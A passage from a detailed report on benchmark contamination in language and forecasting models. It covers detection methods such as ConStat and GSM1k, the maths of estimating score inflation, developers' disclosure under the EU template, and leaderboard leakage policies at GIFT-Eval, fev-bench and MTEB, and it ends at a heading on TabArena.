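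The strongest models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and a company would be unlikely to decontaminate the data for its largest model alone. The strongest models' scores may also have been too close to the maximum to show the effect of a leak.

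### What caused the GSM1k gap

To find out whether memorisation caused the gap, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, though the relationship was moderate. Zhang and colleagues report its strength as 0.36, but describe this figure as a correlation in one place and as a squared correlation in another. If it is the square, the correlation is 0.6.

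Several models did not fit the pattern. Llemma, an open mathematics model, had almost no gap, although it assigned the test a high probability and its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. A version of Mistral trained with a system for grading mathematical reasoning had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the test a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grading system gave the model information about the correct chains of reasoning, even if the problems never appeared in the training data. They conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have tuned their models towards GSM8K.

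*Excess Separability* (2026) adds two more possibilities, that the matching was imperfect and that GSM1k is harder in some way nobody matched. It also suggests an easy check on the first, testing whether a program can sort the problems into the right set from superficial features alone. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the matching had worked. The annotators' near-random guesses suggest that it did, but a program can pick up small differences in wording that people overlook.

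### ConStat's correction for difficulty

Dekoninck and colleagues tried to make exact matching unnecessary. Because they define contamination by its effect, they need to know what benchmark score a model's performance on a similar test would predict, and they use other models to work this out. Their method, ConStat, has four steps:

1. Choose a second test similar to the benchmark, and a set of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from well-known developers and added one that guesses at random.
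2. Run all the models on both tests and fit a curve that converts a score on the second test into the equivalent score on the benchmark.
3. Run the suspect model on the second test and read its expected benchmark score off the curve.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

The curve matches scores by rank. If F_ref(x) is the share of reference models that score at most x on the second test, and F_D is the same for the benchmark, the estimated effect for a model M is

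$$\delta = S_D(M) - F_D^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}}(M))\big)$$

The next table gives invented scores for five reference models, sorted from lowest to highest on each test.

| Rank | Second test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 37% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 62% |

Suppose the suspect model scores 60% on the second test and 72% on the benchmark. A score of 60% ranks third, and the third-ranked score on the benchmark is 37%, so δ is 72 − 37 = 35 points. Comparing the two scores directly would give a difference of only 12 points, because the benchmark is much harder. Dekoninck and colleagues repeat the calculation many times with random selections of the questions and the reference models to judge whether luck could explain the result.

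The meaning of a high δ depends on the second test. If that test consists of reworded benchmark questions, a high δ means that the model depends on the exact wording. If it consists of new questions of the same kind, a high δ means that the model's advantage is limited to the benchmark's own questions. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, a high δ may be due only to a difference in format.

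Dekoninck and colleagues checked ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately trained on test questions or paraphrases of them. With new questions as the second test, ConStat detected 98% of the models. Its estimates also agreed closely with the true effects, which the researchers knew because they had trained each model on only half of a benchmark. On GSM8K, the estimated effect was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones, so these models could still use what they had memorised when the wording changed, unlike the much smaller models trained on copies of MATH.

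The table below gives some of the results for released models.

| Model | Benchmark | Second test | Score | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | New questions | 39.0% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC | New questions | 69.0% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction-trained | HellaSwag | New questions | 85.6% | 3.4 points |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | A different benchmark, MathQA | 58.9% | 36.4 points |

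The Mistral result is fairly convincing because tests on GSM1k had already pointed to the same family of models. People wrote the GSM1k questions, while ConStat's new questions came from GPT-4 Turbo. Meta itself had reported that contamination affected Llama 2 on HellaSwag. The Phi-2 figure is weak evidence of a leak. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but MathQA requires an immediate answer, which Dekoninck and colleagues suspect puts a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage.

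The Phi-2 case also shows that the correction assumes a change of test affects all models of similar ability in the same way. Another limitation is that ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If a leak had raised every model's score by 5 points, the curve would include those 5 points and ConStat would detect no inflation. This matters little when choosing between models, but it leaves the absolute size of the inflation unknown.

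Comparing old questions with new ones of the same kind can also fail to reveal inflation that extends to the whole benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the murder mysteries in MuSR, its accuracy rose as much on the other half as on the half it had seen, so there might be no gap between its scores on the original mysteries and on newly written ones.

### Altered coding tasks in MaxxBench

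Evaluators can also alter existing questions, which takes less work than writing new ones and keeps most of each question the same. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. They changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and adjusted the reference solutions and tests to match. Many coding agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

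*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models, using four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The drops are large, but they are not enough to identify the cause. A model that had memorised the original solutions would tend to repeat them and fail the new tests. A model trained on many similar tasks with the usual conventions would also tend to fail, even if its developer had never used the DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats the drops as a sign of this second kind of training and looks elsewhere for evidence of leaks.

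The altered tasks may also be harder. An unusual requirement is one more thing to get wrong, so a programmer who had never seen either version might fail the altered one more often. The replication did not include people or a model known to be uncontaminated, so it cannot show how much of the drop comes from difficulty. Testing a model released before DeepSWE would help. If its score also fell by 13 points, difficulty could explain all of DeepSeek's drop. If it fell by 3, about 10 points of DeepSeek's drop would need another explanation. The 2.5-point difference between the two drops is weak evidence, since it amounts to four or five of the roughly 178 attempts at the altered tasks.

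### Forecasting data published after a model's release

New test data is easier to get in forecasting, because every day produces more. A model released in 2025 cannot have memorised a temperature from January 2026. In September 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used such data to compare six pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. All 13 methods received data up to the end of 2025 and forecast what came next. The seven groups of time series covered Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates.

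The table gives the lowest average error in each category of method, as a multiple of the error that a simple repeating forecast makes on the earlier data.

| Series | Classical methods | Trained on each dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
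| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups. Their lead over the best other method was 11% to 21% on Wikipedia, but only about 5% on weather and 1% on air quality. The comparison slightly favours them because it picks the best of six pretrained models but the best of only three or four others. On electricity, Theta, a classical method from 2000, ranked first, but its lead over the top pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, the 13 methods did not differ significantly, even though one of them just repeats the last seven values.

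These results rule out memorised test values if the release dates are right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six models came out before 2026 but do not list the dates. All the forecasts started on the same date, and the exchange-rate group has only 29 series, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed there.

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) also found no advantage for Google's TimesFM-3 over classical methods in forecasting 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. The average error was 0.607 for TimesFM-3 and 0.540 for an automatic version of ARIMA, a difference small enough to be due to chance. TimesFM-3 did badly on a few series because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, too far.

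Many developers do not publish a training cutoff. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses the date the developer last changed the model's file on Hugging Face, since the model cannot have trained on later data. The true cutoff may be much earlier, but then the researcher only loses some usable data. The study compares each model's accuracy before and after the date. It also cites the fact that most of the models did no better than a standard econometric method as evidence against widespread contamination. This evidence is weaker, because contamination can raise a poor model's score and still leave it below the standard method's.

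Even when test data comes from after a model's release, researchers who know the outcomes can settle, even without meaning to, on the settings that happen to work. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, points out that its forecasts for the post-release period were made after the outcomes were known. The study therefore also keeps a live log, in which a scheduled program issues each forecast a few hours after midnight, when most of the 96 hours it covers are still to come.

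### When the new data is easier or harder

Newer data can make a comparison misleading, as Yang and colleagues found when they looked for series that Chronos could not have trained on. Series recorded after Chronos's release were easier to forecast than older ones, by about twice the effect they were trying to measure. A leak of the expected size would have been hidden, because the models would still have done better on the new data, so they compared rain gauges from the same years instead.

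*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) pairs prices from a 2014 forecasting competition with newly collected prices from 2025. The later data gives a fairer ranking because most of the models' known training data predates the 2025 prices. But if a model does worse on the 2025 prices, it may have trained on the 2014 ones, or electricity prices may have become harder to predict.

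A classical method fitted to each series can help here, because it has no pretraining to benefit from. Suppose ARIMA's error rises from 1.00 on the old data to 1.20 on the new, and a pretrained model's error rises from 0.80 to 1.08. If the new data were 20% harder for both, the pretrained model's error would have risen only to 0.96. The other 0.12 might be inflation that disappeared on the new data, or prices might have begun to behave in a way that ARIMA adapts to more easily. The correction therefore depends on the same assumption as ConStat's.

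### Subtracting what a language model can recite

People also use general language models to forecast published series such as stock returns, economic indicators and climate indices. These models may have learned the values from their training text. *Recall Residualisation* proposes a way to remove the effect of this recall from the score without collecting new data. The evaluator collects the model's forecasts, then asks the model directly for the value of the series on each date. The evaluator then regresses the forecasts on the recalled values and scores only the part that the regression does not explain.

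If s is the forecast, r the recited value and y the true value, the correlation between the remainder and the truth is

$$\rho_{\text{left}} = \frac{\rho_{sy} - \rho_{sr}\,\rho_{ry}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{sr}^2}}$$

where each ρ on the right is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Suppose the forecasts have a correlation of 0.90 with the truth, the recited values have one of 0.95 with the truth, and the two have one of 0.94 with each other. The numerator is 0.90 − 0.893 = 0.007, and the result is about 0.02. Nearly all the apparent skill has gone.

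The study tested five leading language models on four benchmarks. Correlations with the truth were as high as 0.93 before the subtraction and at most 0.17 after it. By the study's measure, recall accounted for at least 97% of the apparent skill in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs.

The subtraction can also remove real skill. A model that was not trained on a town's temperature for July 2015 can still estimate it sensibly, and the method would count that estimate as recall. This matters less for stock returns, which are so hard to predict that a high correlation is itself a sign of recall. The study also tested dedicated forecasting models on the same months, giving them only the past numbers, and they did about as well as a basic method that predicts each value from the one before. This suggests that the language models drew on the dates and series names in their prompts, which the forecasting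 models did not receive.

### A fresh test is fresh only once

A new test can leak into training data as soon as people use it. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on the questions, but held back a few unused problems in case they did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. A model trained after publication might have been trained on both tests, in which case equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would no longer indicate that its training data was free of test questions.

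OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and 18 months later described it as increasingly contaminated. Its problems had public solutions from the start. DeepSWE was meant to avoid this, and Shi (2026) describes its 113 tasks as original, with no published solution for a model to retrieve. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* judged them unlikely to be in any model's training data. But the task files are now in circulation because outside researchers can run and edit them, and the drops on MaxxBench have already raised the question of whether newer models have trained on them.

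For forecasting, instead of a fixed file, Moghadasi and Ghaderi published the programs that download their data, so that others can rebuild the test with later dates. But recent data is scarce, and by September 2026 there were only eight complete months to test on, so they had to shorten their monthly forecasts from the usual 18 months to eight.

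## Why the size of the inflation stays unknown

The inflation in a score can be calculated from three numbers. An outsider usually knows none of them, and a developer who can search the training data is still missing one.

### One score, two possible leaks

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's questions was in a model's training data. If a is the model's accuracy on those questions, and b is the accuracy it would have had on the same questions without exposure, the inflation is

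$$I = c\,(a - b)$$

The table applies this to a model with a score of 80% on a leaderboard and an accuracy of 95% on the leaked questions.

| | Smaller leak | Larger leak |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions leaked (c) | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy on leaked questions (a) | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the other questions | 76.25% | 57.5% |
| Leaderboard score | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on leaked questions without exposure (b) | 70% | 50% |
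| Inflation | 5 points | 27 points |
| Score without the leak | 75% | 53% |

Either leak could produce the same leaderboard entry. Without the training data, nobody outside the company knows c or can calculate a, because calculating a requires knowing which questions leaked. The formula also assumes that exposure to the leaked questions does not help with the rest. When it does help, as with Olmo 3 on the murder mysteries, the formula underestimates the inflation.

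Now suppose a second model scores 74% and had no test questions in its training data. With the smaller leak, the first model is still slightly better, at 75%. With the larger leak, it is 21 points worse. A reader of the leaderboard can't tell which case applies, and if the second model's training data is also undisclosed, its score is uncertain too.

Disclosure would narrow the range of possible inflation. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If the model would do at least that well without the leak, the inflation in a score of 80% could be anything from 0 to 55 points. If disclosure showed that 20% of the questions had leaked and that the model answered 95% of those correctly, the inflation could be at most 0.2 × (95 − 25) = 14 points, which is still enough to reorder most leaderboards.

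### The accuracy nobody observes

The remaining unknown, b, is the accuracy the model would have had if it had not been trained on the leaked questions. To measure it, the developer has to train the model again without them. Salesforce did this with Moirai, and Olmo 3's developers did it for one stage of training, but for the largest models it would mean repeating a very expensive run to correct a benchmark score.

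The estimated inflation would also depend on what the developer removed. A model retrained without exact duplicates of the benchmark items might still learn from semantic duplicates and score almost as well as before, so the inflation would look small. If the developer removed those too, the retrained model's score would probably be lower and the estimated inflation larger. Two developers could therefore report different figures for the same model, and both could be correct under their own definitions of a duplicate.

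*Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to estimate the effect of contamination without an uncontaminated version of the model for comparison. Anthropic searched its pretraining data and found most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers. It then altered the questions or images to make 100 variants of about the same difficulty. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals, as did a Google model and an OpenAI model, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect.

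This is reasonable evidence against a large effect. But a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the variants may have been slightly easier, which would hide some inflation.

For MMMU-Pro, a test that combines university-level questions with images, the search found a large fraction of the images in the training data. This gave Anthropic evidence about c, but it could not estimate b because it could not easily make equally difficult variants, so it left the score out.

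On SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each repair with the original and estimate the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. The Claude model was meant to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious repairs. Verbatim recall is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although a model could still reproduce the idea of a memorised repair in different code.

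### Why clean questions are a poor substitute

The comparison of scores that developers have used since GPT-3 replaces b with d, the model's accuracy on the questions that did not leak. It misstates the inflation by

$$c\,(a-d) - c\,(a-b) = c\,(b-d)$$

The error disappears only if the model would have scored the same on both groups without the leak. In the smaller leak above, d is 76.25% and b is 70%, so the comparison gives 3.75 points of inflation when the true figure is 5.

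Leaked questions are likely to differ from the rest, because older questions have had more time to spread across the web and popular ones attract more explanations. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed developers' reporting of overlap in 2024, searched the Pile for text from several benchmarks. One match came from an MMLU question about whether a normal subgroup of a normal subgroup is always normal in the whole group. It is not, and algebra courses often teach this explicitly. A model that had never trained on MMLU could well answer correctly, so b would be high for this question and the leak would add little. If leaked questions are generally easier, the comparison exaggerates inflation.

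The difference can also run the other way, as it did for Tabula-8B, whose possibly leaked tables were the harder ones.

GPT-4 is an example of how the age of test problems complicates the comparison. OpenAI reported strong results on Codeforces programming problems and said that they were not contaminated. According to Zhang and colleagues, someone later showed that the model solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. A gap of 100 percentage points is hard to explain by difficulty alone, but it doesn't measure inflation, because the sample was tiny and the newer problems may have been harder.

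Misclassified questions add a further error. Some of the matches in the Pile were only stock phrases, such as the usual opening of a programming problem's input instructions. If the search counts these questions as leaked, the "leaked" group includes questions the model never trained on, which tends to hide the effect of leakage. Missed paraphrases also hide it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions leaked, but the search finds only 200 because the rest were reworded. The model answers 95% of the 400 leaked questions correctly and 70% of the other 600. Without exposure, it would have answered 70% of all 1,000 correctly.

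In that case the score is 80%, the accuracy on the 200 questions the search found is 95%, and the accuracy on the other 800 is 76.25%. A developer would see the same figures as for the smaller leak in the table, but the inflation is 10 points instead of 5.

A clean reference model can correct for difficulty. If the reference scores 66% on the leaked questions and 60% on the rest, the leaked ones appear to be 6 points easier, so b would be about 76.25 + 6 = 82.25%. The estimated inflation falls to 0.2 × (95 − 82.25), or about 2.6 points. Like ConStat, this correction assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, and it doesn't account for paraphrases that the search missed. It also needs a reference known to be clean. Tabular researchers have one in XGBoost, but most language benchmarks have no equivalent.

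The Anti-Hack score avoids the question by counting every leaked answer as wrong, which amounts to setting b at zero.

### What developers disclose

In the 2024 survey, four of the nine developers who met the standard had released their training data, and the other five had published an analysis or a filtering method. The standard was low, since Zhang and colleagues asked only for an overlap figure for each test set and a clear description of the method, and did not judge the method's quality. A developer that filtered its data before training could count as having reported zero overlap, even though such filters miss most paraphrases. Google's description of its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro was too thin to qualify. Three of the nine developers qualified only after the researchers contacted them.

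*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent general assessment, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator, new that year, was whether the company measures and discloses overlap between its training data and its capability tests. No company did so adequately, including IBM, whose overall score of 95 was the highest in the index's history. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

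Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and Writer had met the standard in the earlier survey and were among the 13. This apparent step backwards is hard to interpret, because the index covered newer models, did not include the four organisations that had qualified by releasing their data, and may have applied a stricter test. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because the index replaced many of its indicators and added companies. However, Wan and colleagues identify cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had published before.

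Reports on more recent models describe training data in general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) calls it "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The section on training data mentions deduplication and filtering but names no dataset. It does give a cutoff date of June 2026, which helps evaluators build tests from later material.

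Developers sometimes report overlap for individual benchmarks, as Anthropic did for CharXiv. Each developer chooses which benchmarks to check and how, so readers can't use these reports to compare models from different companies.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, both in pretraining and in later stages. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, though the notice also mentions researchers who want to study a model's limitations. The template has no field for benchmarks, but some of the answers could still help researchers look for overlap between benchmarks and training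 data.

| Subject | What the developer has to state | Possible use in finding leaked tests |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens | Very rough estimate of how diluted a leak would be |
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of all public data of the same type | Outsiders could search the named collections |
| Crawled websites | The largest 10% of domains, by amount of content | Could reveal that a site hosting tests was crawled, but not which pages |
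| Date | When the developer last collected data | Rules out tests first published later |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Suggests which other models' leaks might have been passed on |

The 3% threshold excludes almost every test set. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens, and the MATH test set is about 200,000 times smaller than that. The developer has to describe smaller datasets only in general terms and does not have to disclose the proportions of its data mixture.

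OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) omits even some of what the template requests. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but not which snapshots OpenAI used. The snapshots matter because some of the 2025 crawls contained most of GSM8K and others almost none of it. The template also requests the domain names of crawled websites, but the summary lists categories instead, such as technical repositories and government resources. It states that some data was collected as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release, so only a very new benchmark could be ruled out of the training data by its date alone.

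Even a complete list of a model's training sources would not establish that its training data contained test questions. A developer that names a snapshot may have filtered out the pages with test questions, and one that lists GitHub as a source has not revealed which files it kept. Orr (2026) argues more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that disclosing what a dataset contains will not produce accountability while the practices and standards behind it stay hidden. For contamination, the most important of these practices is filtering, which determines which test questions remain in the training data.

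### Compliance with the EU rules

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the obligation since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Large developers were slow to disclose their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes OpenAI and Google for releasing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of the training data. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four public summaries of training data and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

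Many more summaries have appeared since enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group where two of those three authors work, reported 39 in early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its tracking page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one that the group believes should have one.

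The group grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 received C and D+. Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a high grade does not mean the model's benchmark scores are free of inflation. Bria AI's image model did well partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

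In the August review, the AI Accountability Lab noted that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version and that none had listed the websites they crawled. These omissions affect contamination research as much as copyright claims.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stricter enforcement could produce dataset names and domain lists, but not figures for the overlap between training data and benchmarks, because the law does not require them. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will also not check whether particular works were used in training.

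### Why developers keep training data secret

Developers mainly want to protect trade secrets. The choice and proportions of training data affect how good a model is, and a competitor could copy them. The European Commission accepted this argument when it designed the template, so the template covers only broad ranges and large datasets.

California's AB 2013, a similar law that took effect in January 2026, has had much the same result. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with high-level descriptions that appear designed to comply without revealing details of particular datasets.

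Copyright is probably another reason developers don't disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one lawsuit over training data for $1.5 billion, and publishing a list of sources would make further claims easier to bring. Some of the data is also private or comes from users, so a developer could not simply release all of it.

Developers probably lack an incentive to disclose what percentage of a public benchmark they found in their training data. Reporting an overlap casts doubt on a developer's own score, while competitors that report nothing keep their places on the leaderboard. Confidentiality doesn't explain withholding the percentage, because it identifies no supplier and reveals almost nothing about the data mixture.

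### Proposals for reporting overlap

Zhang and colleagues propose that any developer who publishes a score on a public test set should also publish overlap statistics or release the training data, just as statisticians are expected to report confidence intervals. A developer who publishes statistics would choose the method and keep the data private, which largely answers the objection about trade secrets. Outsiders could not verify the statistics directly, but they could compare them with the results of tests on the model's output and question any large disagreement.

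Figures from different developers would be hard to compare, however, because developers search for strings of different lengths. Zhang and colleagues found differences even between models from the same company, without a clear reason. They therefore drew up a common procedure, with shared benchmarks and software that each developer could run on its own data. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did. Zhang and colleagues also attributed this to a lack of incentives. A rule from the leaderboards or regulators might change this.

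They also suggest reporting different types of match separately, because a copied question and a quotation from a news article affect a score differently. Developers could help further by publishing which questions matched and whether the model answered each one correctly. Other researchers could then calculate c, a and d themselves, run reference models on the same two groups and correct for difficulty. For a public benchmark, this would reveal very little about the rest of the training data.

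Developers could also let outsiders query the data without downloading it. The search tool built by Xu and colleagues already does this for public web text. A developer could offer a restricted version that returns only the number of matches for each test question. The closest provision in the EU's rules recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular website. It covers domains, not individual texts, so it would not show whether a test question was in the data.

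A string search would also miss paraphrases and translations, like the ones that brought GPQA into Soofi S. Finding those requires a search by meaning, which takes so much computing that the developer would probably have to run it. The search would give a better estimate of c, but the developer would still need a clean model, or a convincing substitute, to convert that estimate into a number of points.

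## How benchmark maintainers have responded

Most developers will not release their training data, so benchmark maintainers either ask them what their models were trained on or try to keep the test data from being used in training. Those who run the main leaderboards for forecasting, text embedding and tabular data ask the developers.

### GIFT-Eval's leakage column

To enter a model on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, a developer submits one file of scores and one describing the model. Aksu and colleagues require the developer to state in the second file whether the training data overlaps with the test data. The answer must be yes if the developer trained on any dataset in the test collection, unless the model was trained only on the training portions that GIFT-Eval supplies, which end before the test period begins.

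The submitter also chooses a model type. A pretrained model counts as zero-shot only if it has no test leakage and was not trained on GIFT-Eval's training portions. Training on those portions does not count as leakage, so a submitter can report no leakage for a model that is not zero-shot.

According to GIFT-Eval's update log, the maintainers added the leakage column on 5 August 2025, after several independent groups had asked for fairer comparisons. They added the zero-shot type 20 days later.

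Answering yes does not change a model's scores, but readers can filter the table to see only models without leakage. One answer covers all 97 tasks, so a model trained on one small test dataset gets the same label as a model trained on all of them.

The rules state no penalty for a false answer. Since October 2025, the leaderboard has also shown whether the submitter published code to repeat the evaluation. Outsiders can use that code to confirm the reported score, but a model that trained on the test will get the same inflated score each time. Outsiders can catch a false answer only if the developer has described the training data somewhere else. Two honest developers could also answer differently, since forecasters disagree about whether a resampled copy of a dataset counts as overlap.

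### Replaced scores on fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) ask for more detail in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, and act on the answers. For each task, the developer of a pretrained model must state whether any part of the dataset was in the training data, including the part from before the test period, which GIFT-Eval's leakage question leaves out. Copies of the dataset at a different frequency do not count, although Meyer and colleagues argue that they should.

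If a model has trained on a task's data, the maintainers replace its result on that task with the result of Chronos-Bolt, which they describe as the strongest fully zero-shot model of its kind when the benchmark came out. They considered two simpler rules. Dropping the task for that model alone would leave models with scores from different sets of tasks, and dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark each time a new model had trained on another task's data.

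The effect on a model's position depends on how its overall score works. For R tasks, the skill score is

$$S = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)$$

where E_r is the model's error on task r and B_r the error of a simple seasonal forecast. A score of 40% means that the model's error is typically 40% lower than the simple forecast's. The table gives the declared overlap and the skill scores for forecasts of the whole distribution.

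| Model | Tasks with declared overlap | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 1% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10% | 42.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 8% | 40.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 28% | 39.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0% | 38.9% |

Suppose a model as good as Chronos-2 had trained on 28 of the tasks, and Chronos-Bolt did about as well on those as on the rest. Replacing the model's results on the 28 tasks with Chronos-Bolt's would lower its score from 47.3% to about 45%. The same rule would raise the score of a weaker model that got 30% on the other 72 tasks to nearly 33%. Shchur and colleagues want the rule to discourage training on benchmark data, but it does so only for models better than Chronos-Bolt.

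As a check, they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the 10 tasks that at least one other model had trained on. The order of the remaining models did not change.

Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on honest self-reporting, but they think it is the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting leakage automatically would require membership inference, which is unreliable even for language models. They point out that every developer of an open-weight forecasting model already publishes the necessary information. That makes a false answer easier to notice, but a copy of a dataset listed under another name can still go unnoticed. Shchur and colleagues did this work at Amazon, which also makes Chronos, so the company's own declarations determine whether the top model and the substitute count as uncontaminated.

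Other researchers use the declarations too. *TS-ICL*, a 2026 paper on a new forecasting model, compares that model with the strongest ones on fev-bench but leaves Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 out of the main comparison because their training data overlaps with the benchmark. It keeps Toto-1.0, which has an 8% overlap, whereas TimesFM-2.5 has 10%. Disclosing the overlap therefore kept TimesFM-2.5 out of the main comparison and lowered its leaderboard score by a fraction of a point.

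### MTEB's zero-shot percentage

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, ranks models that turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. Many of its datasets have a training portion as well as a test, and developers often use the training portion. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, consider this the main problem, more than the presence of test examples in training data. For each model they calculate

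$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where n_train is the number of benchmark datasets that the model trained on and n_total the number in the benchmark. A model that trained on 2 of 40 datasets has a zero-shot score of 95%. The percentage appears beside the model's results and does not change them.

The maintainers first tried a stricter filter for the leaderboard, which a contributor called x-tabdeveloping (2025) proposed in *Zero shot* in January 2025. They argued about models whose developers keep their training data secret. One contributor wanted to hide these models because showing them would reward secrecy. Kenneth Enevoldsen, a maintainer, worried that without commercial models such as OpenAI's, most of the tables would be nearly empty, and that users would switch the filter off or go to another leaderboard.

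They compromised by showing these models with a warning sign and hiding those known to have trained on the benchmark. As a result, a model disappeared from the default table if its developer admitted to using one training portion, but stayed if the developer disclosed nothing. Users complained that this penalised honesty, and Chung and colleagues replaced the filter with the percentage.

Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models on the older English version of MTEB had trained on some of its tasks, and they attribute the models' scores to this. The models may also be better for other reasons, such as their size. A developer of the embedding model Arctic Embed made a stronger case in the January discussion, reporting that several competitive models did much worse on CLEF, a little-known test that was not in their training data.

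Developers still have to list their training datasets when they submit a model, according to SBERT's *Evaluation with MTEB*, a guide for users of an embedding library. They may not know the full list. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95%, but it was built on Mistral 7B, whose pretraining data is secret. The score can therefore cover only the data that e5-mistral-7b-instruct's developers added. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found complete test questions and their reference answers in the output of some public base models, and warned researchers not to assume that a base model is uncontaminated.

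### Rerunning submissions on TabArena

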